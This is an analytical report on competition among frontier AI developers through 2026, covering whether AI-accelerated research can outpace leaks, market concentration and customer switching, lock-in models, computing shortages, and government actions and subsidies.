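Here e₁ is how much faster researchers improve training methods when existing methods are better, e₂ is how much faster they do so when models are more capable, and e₃ is how much more capable models become when methods are better. In most industries e₁ is well below 1, because people find the easy improvements first. If e₁ were 0.2 and e₃ were 0.5, e₂ would have to exceed 1.6.

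They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on an index of model capability made research at least 15 percent more productive, because each point in effect takes 15 percent more research than the last. Since coding agents arrived, the gain in productivity has been about 9 percent per point, though it seems to be rising. At that rate, with fixed staff and computing power, each point would take 5 or 6 percent longer than the one before. The 15 and 9 percent figures are both rough, and a leader could benefit from the feedback long before it reached the threshold.

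Computing power could limit how much a better model helps its developer stay ahead. In 2024, OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments and other development work. If a better model proposes experiments faster than the company's chips can run them, a rival with more chips may still learn faster. Models could also get much better at improving code but not at the broader work that customers pay for.

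METR found in November 2026 that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization tasks. Research as a whole may not have sped up as much, because coding is only part of the work. If coding takes 30 percent of a project's time and AI makes it twice as fast, the project still takes 85 percent as long.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The lab's newest model scored above the trend, but the lab attributed this to more computing power and investment.

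The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The statements are hard to reconcile. The lab's research may have changed quickly, but people also use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from a technology that helps develop itself to fully automated research, as Cunningham and colleagues note. The October report is better evidence because it includes measurements, although only from one company.

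An example shows how this feedback would compete with leaks. Suppose a follower would need six months at its usual pace to reach the leader's current level. Each month of lead makes the leader's research 4 percent faster than the follower's, because the leader has a better model to work with. Meanwhile, the follower picks up a share m of what it lacks every month through distillation, new staff and published papers. If the gap is G months now, next month it will be

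G · (1 + 0.04 − m).

| Share of the gap that leaks each month | Gap at the start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 9.6 | 15.4 | 24.6 |
| 4% | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10% | 6 months | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

In the bottom row, the follower learns about 72 percent of each finding within a year, and the lead almost disappears even though the leader always does faster research. But if AI became more useful, so that each month of lead made research 12 percent faster, the gap would grow to almost ten months after two years at the same rate of leakage.

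Nobody has measured either percentage. The falling lag of open-weight models suggests that leaks have been the stronger force so far, but that lag covers only released models. If a developer keeps its best model for its own research, its research speeds up and its rivals cannot distil the model. Its lead could then grow for some time while the measured lag stayed the same or fell.

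## Frontier AI, 2023 to 2026: can customers switch, and what do states do?

Akimitsu scores the use of frontier AI models at about 1,150 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), far below the 10,000 for leading-edge lithography and the 8,100 for advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory chips into a single AI processor. One would expect a low score if rivals match each new model within months and customers can easily switch to them. The index is much higher by other measures of the same market.

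### How concentrated is the market for AI models?

The 1,150 comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to more than 400 models through one interface. On 20 July 2026 its largest provider had 19 percent of the traffic. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimates that OpenRouter handles about 2 percent of the tokens people use worldwide. OpenRouter's figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

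Counting tokens also gives cheap and expensive models the same weight. Chinese open-weight models had about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter that month. Open models had 19 percent of business use but 4 percent of business spending, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report on what companies pay for AI. Those shares imply that businesses paid five to six times as much per unit of use for closed models as for open ones.

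Menlo also gives each developer's share of what businesses spend on access to models. Anthropic's share rose from 40 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2026, and OpenAI's from 27 to 31 percent, while Google's fell from 21 to 9 percent. The two spending rows below follow from these shares, and the others are Akimitsu's:

| Market | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | about 490 | 20 |
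| Use of models on OpenRouter, July 2026 | about 1,150 | 9 |
| Business spending on model access, 2025 | about 2,770 | 3.6 |
| Business spending on model access, 2026 | about 4,070 | 2.5 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1 |

The top row counts 164 frontier models in a single year, using a much looser definition of "frontier" than Goldstein and Salib, who count three or four companies. The spending rows are more useful for judging whether the frontier is narrowing to one or two firms, and they show that the market became much more concentrated in a year.

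However, Menlo has invested in Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with a stake in OpenAI, surveyed large companies in late 2025. Its report, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, gives OpenAI about 56 percent of their spending, more than double Menlo's figure for OpenAI that year. Each firm's survey puts the company it has invested in ahead. The surveys also cover different customers and perhaps different products, so some of the gap may reflect those differences.

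Payment records are less open to this problem. Ramp, which manages expenses for businesses, can see which AI companies its customers pay. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April 2026, when 34.4 percent of these businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3 percent paid OpenAI (Axios, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026). By October, 44.8 percent paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI and 6.3 percent paid SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business (Kharazian, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, 2026). These figures support Menlo's ranking but not the size of Anthropic's lead. The customers are mostly American, and according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026), Ramp's index counts how many businesses pay each company, not how much they pay.

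### Developers who call a model through an interface

A developer using OpenRouter can try a different model by changing one setting. A 2025 essay by tmychow found that the median model stayed among the five most used for only about three weeks. The average was just over six weeks because a few models lasted much longer. The essay attributes this turnover to developers' sensitivity to performance.

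A model can also leave the top five because its own maker has replaced it. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, developers on OpenRouter adopted it within weeks and used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet less, but use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama did not obviously change. In a survey of 150 technical leaders, covered in BigDATAwire's *Menlo Ventures Report* (2025), 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same company over the past year, 23 percent had changed nothing, and only 11 percent had changed supplier. The three-week figure therefore greatly overstates how often developers leave a company.

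Some customers stayed even when a rival model cost less and scored higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens of input and scored 60.4 percent on a coding test, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 percent. Developers still used Claude more. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the test didn't measure, or that coding tools worked better with it. But his data end less than three weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, and OpenRouter's first version of it limited how much each developer could use, so the comparison is hardly fair to Google.

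*State of AI* (2026), a study by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, followed users for longer and grouped them by the month they started using a model. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40 percent of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using it five months later. According to the study, these users stayed because the models were the first to do a job they needed done. Once they had built a working system, they had little reason to rebuild it for a slightly better model.

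That would give a developer a lasting reward for being first, even if its technical lead lasted only a few months. The evidence is suggestive at best, because people who try a new model in its first month may be keener than those who come later, and the study picked out the loyal groups after seeing which ones had stayed.

Borri and colleagues found that the average OpenRouter account used more than five models and that 70 percent of accounts used at least two providers. People who want only one model have less reason to join OpenRouter, so the share using more than one provider is probably lower elsewhere.

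### Companies that build around one supplier

An agent that can read a company's email or change its code takes more work to replace. To switch suppliers, the company must repeat much of the work of connecting the agent to internal systems, deciding what it may do, reviewing how the supplier handles confidential data, and testing the results. Chip designers face similar work when they change foundries, although a company can usually move one agent at a time.

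This kind of use is growing quickly. Agents now account for 80 percent of tokens on OpenRouter, according to Menlo. Coding is the largest business use, and about $24 billion of the $34 billion that companies spent on it went to tools sold by AI developers. These tools normally run the seller's own models, so a programmer who wants to leave the model often has to give up the tool as well. Independent tools like Cursor let users choose the model.

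Retention figures suggest that companies can still leave an AI provider. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that about 4 percent of businesses cancelled each month at both Anthropic and OpenAI around January 2026. At that rate, 39 percent of customers would leave within a year. Many of the businesses that cancelled may be small, since Ramp counts a business with one subscription the same as one that spends millions.

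Anthropic did not grow by taking customers from OpenAI. In January, 79 percent of its customers also paid OpenAI. The share of all businesses paying both had risen from 8 to 16 percent in a year. Ramp suggested that companies might want different models for different teams, or might be trying a second supplier before settling on one, in which case the overlap would later shrink.

By October, the share of businesses paying both Anthropic and OpenAI had grown to at least 28.6 percent, since the shares paying each company add up to 85.4 percent but only 56.8 percent of businesses paid for any AI. Surveys of large companies show a similar pattern. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that 81 percent of chief information officers had three or more families of models in testing or production, up from 68 percent a year earlier. That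 figure is weaker evidence because it includes models still in testing, and testing a model costs very little.

More companies bought from both leaders in 2026, but spending still became more concentrated, which is possible because buyers need not split their money evenly. A second contract is still valuable because the buyer has already approved the supplier and can move work to it quickly. Airlines get the same benefit from dividing their orders between Boeing and Airbus, but at a higher cost.

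The customers who provide most of the revenue are probably among those best able to switch. Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. Many of these are technology companies backed by venture capital, with engineers who can compare models and rewrite software. OpenAI's share of business use has already fallen quickly, from 50 percent at the end of 2023 to 25 percent by mid-2025 (Menlo Ventures, 2025).

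Cost-conscious companies often stay with the same supplier and choose a cheaper model. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that some had set company-wide defaults to reduce use of the most expensive models. Growth in use came mainly from cheaper OpenAI and Anthropic models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra and the Sonnet series. Even so, the leading companies' most capable models accounted for 69.5 percent of spending in October, slightly more than in September.

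### A model of experience and switching

Xu and colleagues work out when a company that builds its product on one developer's model will stay with that developer. In the first period, only one developer offers a model. It sets a fee and decides how much to disclose, from basic documentation to the model's weights. In the second period, a rival enters with a low fee.

In the basic version of the theory, what the company learns from using the first model is useless with any other. What the developer discloses, such as tools and technical details, makes its own model easier to adapt but later helps the company adapt the rival's too. Let Q be how much the company uses the model in the first period, k how much it learns per unit of use, and η how much the developer discloses. The cost of adapting a model in the second period is then proportional to

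1/(1 + kQ) for the first developer's model and 1/(1 + η) for the rival's.

If the two developers charge the same fee and disclose equally in the second period, the company stays with the first as long as

kQ ≥ η.

The first developer has three sensible strategies. It can charge a high fee, disclose everything and let the customer go. It can keep the high fee and hold back enough information to make switching unattractive. Or it can charge a low fee, so that the customer uses the model more and gains more experience with it. Working through one of the paper's numerical examples, in which k is 0.03, gives:

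| First developer's strategy | Fee at first | Disclosure (η) | Use at first (Q) | Experience (kQ) | Customer stays? | Profit over both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High fee, full disclosure | 2.0 | 0.55 | 12.4 | 0.37 | No | 24.8 |
| High fee, limited disclosure | 2.0 | 0.32 | 10.5 | 0.32 | Yes | 36.1 |
| Low fee, limited disclosure | 0.8 | 0.38 | 12.7 | 0.38 | Yes | 25.9 |

Here the developer does best by charging a high fee and withholding information. With other numbers, the developer can do better by letting the customer leave if learning is weak, or by charging the low fee if learning is strong. A low price for AI could therefore reflect strong competition or an attempt to lock customers in.

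If half of the experience carried over to other models, the customer in the middle row would leave unless the developer disclosed even less. Some of what a company learns clearly carries over, such as which tasks to give an agent and how to check its work. Knowing how a particular model tends to fail may help little with another.

Nobody has measured k for real companies. The theory also assumes that the two models are about equally capable, so that only fees and the cost of adaptation matter. A company might repeat months of work to get a model that can do something its current one cannot. This kind of lock-in should matter more if the leading models become closer in capability.

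### Consumers

Consumers have almost no technical reason to stay with one chatbot. They can install another app in a minute and keep both. If they switch, they may lose the stored history of questions and preferences that the old chatbot uses, and they have to learn a new product.

tmychow expects habit to make this market more concentrated than the one for developers. People do not usually put the same query to five search engines, and the essay argues that they treat chatbots in the same way, staying with the one they know best. On this view, a company could displace ChatGPT only with a lead so large that people noticed it the first time they tried the product. The essay had little direct evidence, and used the number of app-store reviews as a stand-in for market share.

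Usage in 2026 only partly supports the argument. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier, as PPC Land reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. A monthly count includes people who use an app only once or twice, so OpenAI is probably still well ahead. But habit has not prevented Gemini's growth. Google already reached most of Gemini's new users through its other products, and a start-up without that reach would find it much harder to get people to try an equally good chatbot.

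### Do computing shortages create second suppliers?

A supplier that runs out of computing power has to turn customers away, slow its service or raise its prices. Fradkin suggests that limited capacity may keep any one company from capturing the market. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) lists a shortage of computing power among the threats to Anthropic's lead.

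Anthropic's share of businesses then rose by another ten percentage points in six months. OpenAI's share rose by eight points over the same period, so neither firm's share grew because the other's shrank. Anthropic's heavy purchases of short-term computing in the third quarter suggest that it preferred to lose money rather than send customers elsewhere.

Prices don't suggest a severe shortage either. The average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by early autumn, and Kharazian reports a further fall of 21 percent in one month. Memory chips, by contrast, were scarce and became much more expensive in 2026. The comparison is imperfect, because the average price of AI also falls when customers move to cheaper models or developers run models more efficiently.

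SpaceXAI may be the best evidence for the shortage theory. Kharazian says it has an immense advantage in computing, and its share of businesses rose by 2.2 percentage points in October alone. But he also credits a good coding tool and a popular agent. Some buyers probably keep a second supplier in case the first is overloaded, but more seem to do so because they want different models for different jobs.

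### Governments as customers and regulators

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), by contrast, has excluded one of its suppliers, Anthropic. The company had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

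The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority agreed with the government that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

The designation takes defence work away from Anthropic and leaves it for other leading developers. So far it has not visibly harmed Anthropic's wider business, since the company's share of paying businesses kept rising through October. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic and still get comparable models from other companies. A government that excluded ASML would have to give up new EUV machines, because no other company makes them.

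Regulators can also remove a competitor from a market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to restrict sales of general-purpose AI models, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). If the Commission used this power against one of the leading companies, European customers would have fewer suppliers, at least until the company complied.

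In theory, rules meant to make switching easier can leave customers worse off. Xu and colleagues examine a law that requires full disclosure. Under their theory, the developer may respond by giving up on keeping the customer and charging a higher fee while it can. The customer then uses the model less in the first period, and this loss can outweigh the later benefit of an easier switch. This harm can disappear if experience with one model carries over to another.

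### Does state support resemble launch aid?

Launch aid from European governments kept Airbus in business through years when it sold almost nothing. Government support for AI works differently in several places, and most of it is small compared with what the leading developers spend.

In November 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*). *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (EUbusiness, 2026) describes a proposal to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 percent by 2030.

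The €30 billion is roughly half of what Anthropic alone has already committed to pay in the year to September 2027. If one European developer got all of it, the effect might be close to that of launch aid. If many universities, start-ups and manufacturers share the centres, Europe will use more AI but may not gain another frontier developer. Even with enough computing, a European developer would still have to win customers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

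Some Chinese cities have tried subsidizing the use of computing. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) reports that Beijing committed 100 million yuan a year (about $14 million) to companies that provide services based on large models. Shenzhen, Shanghai and Chengdu have similar schemes. Beijing's annual subsidy would cover about seven hours of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, which came to about $49 million a day.

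Subsidies to users may not help a challenger. In Qian and colleagues' theory, paying part of the cost of adapting models benefits consumers only when computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap. Xu and colleagues find that an established developer may respond to a subsidy by raising its fee by more than the subsidy. Launch aid avoided this problem because it went directly to the companies that built Airbus's planes.

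The Chinese developers are the closest parallel to Airbus. Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 frontier models that Akimitsu counts for 2025, and American organizations released 68. Chinese developers have done particularly well with models that anyone can download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that China's share of downloads reached 17.1 percent, overtaking the American share of 15.8 percent. By August 2026, other people had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

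These developers don't depend on the state the way early Airbus did. Alibaba gives away Qwen's weights but charges companies to run the models on its cloud. It also has income from other businesses, so it could probably continue without subsidies.

Chinese models have also taken little revenue from the American leaders, whereas Airbus eventually outsold Boeing. Ramp estimates that at most 3.6 percent of American businesses use open models. The estimate counts every customer of routing services such as OpenRouter, many of whom use only closed models, so the real figure is probably lower. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no visible effect on the number of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so a business that objects to the leaders' prices can use one instead for all but the hardest work.

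National rivalry could still limit how far the industry narrows. Akimitsu's index, calculated as if each country were a single firm, is about 4,000 for models released in 2025, because China and the United States made nearly all of them. His 2026 figure is higher, about 5,539, but is based on only 23 models. Neither government is likely to accept relying on the other's AI for military or intelligence work, so each has a reason to pay for its own developer if the market will not support one. If both did so, at least two developers would stay in business worldwide, although a customer in either country might have only one to choose from.
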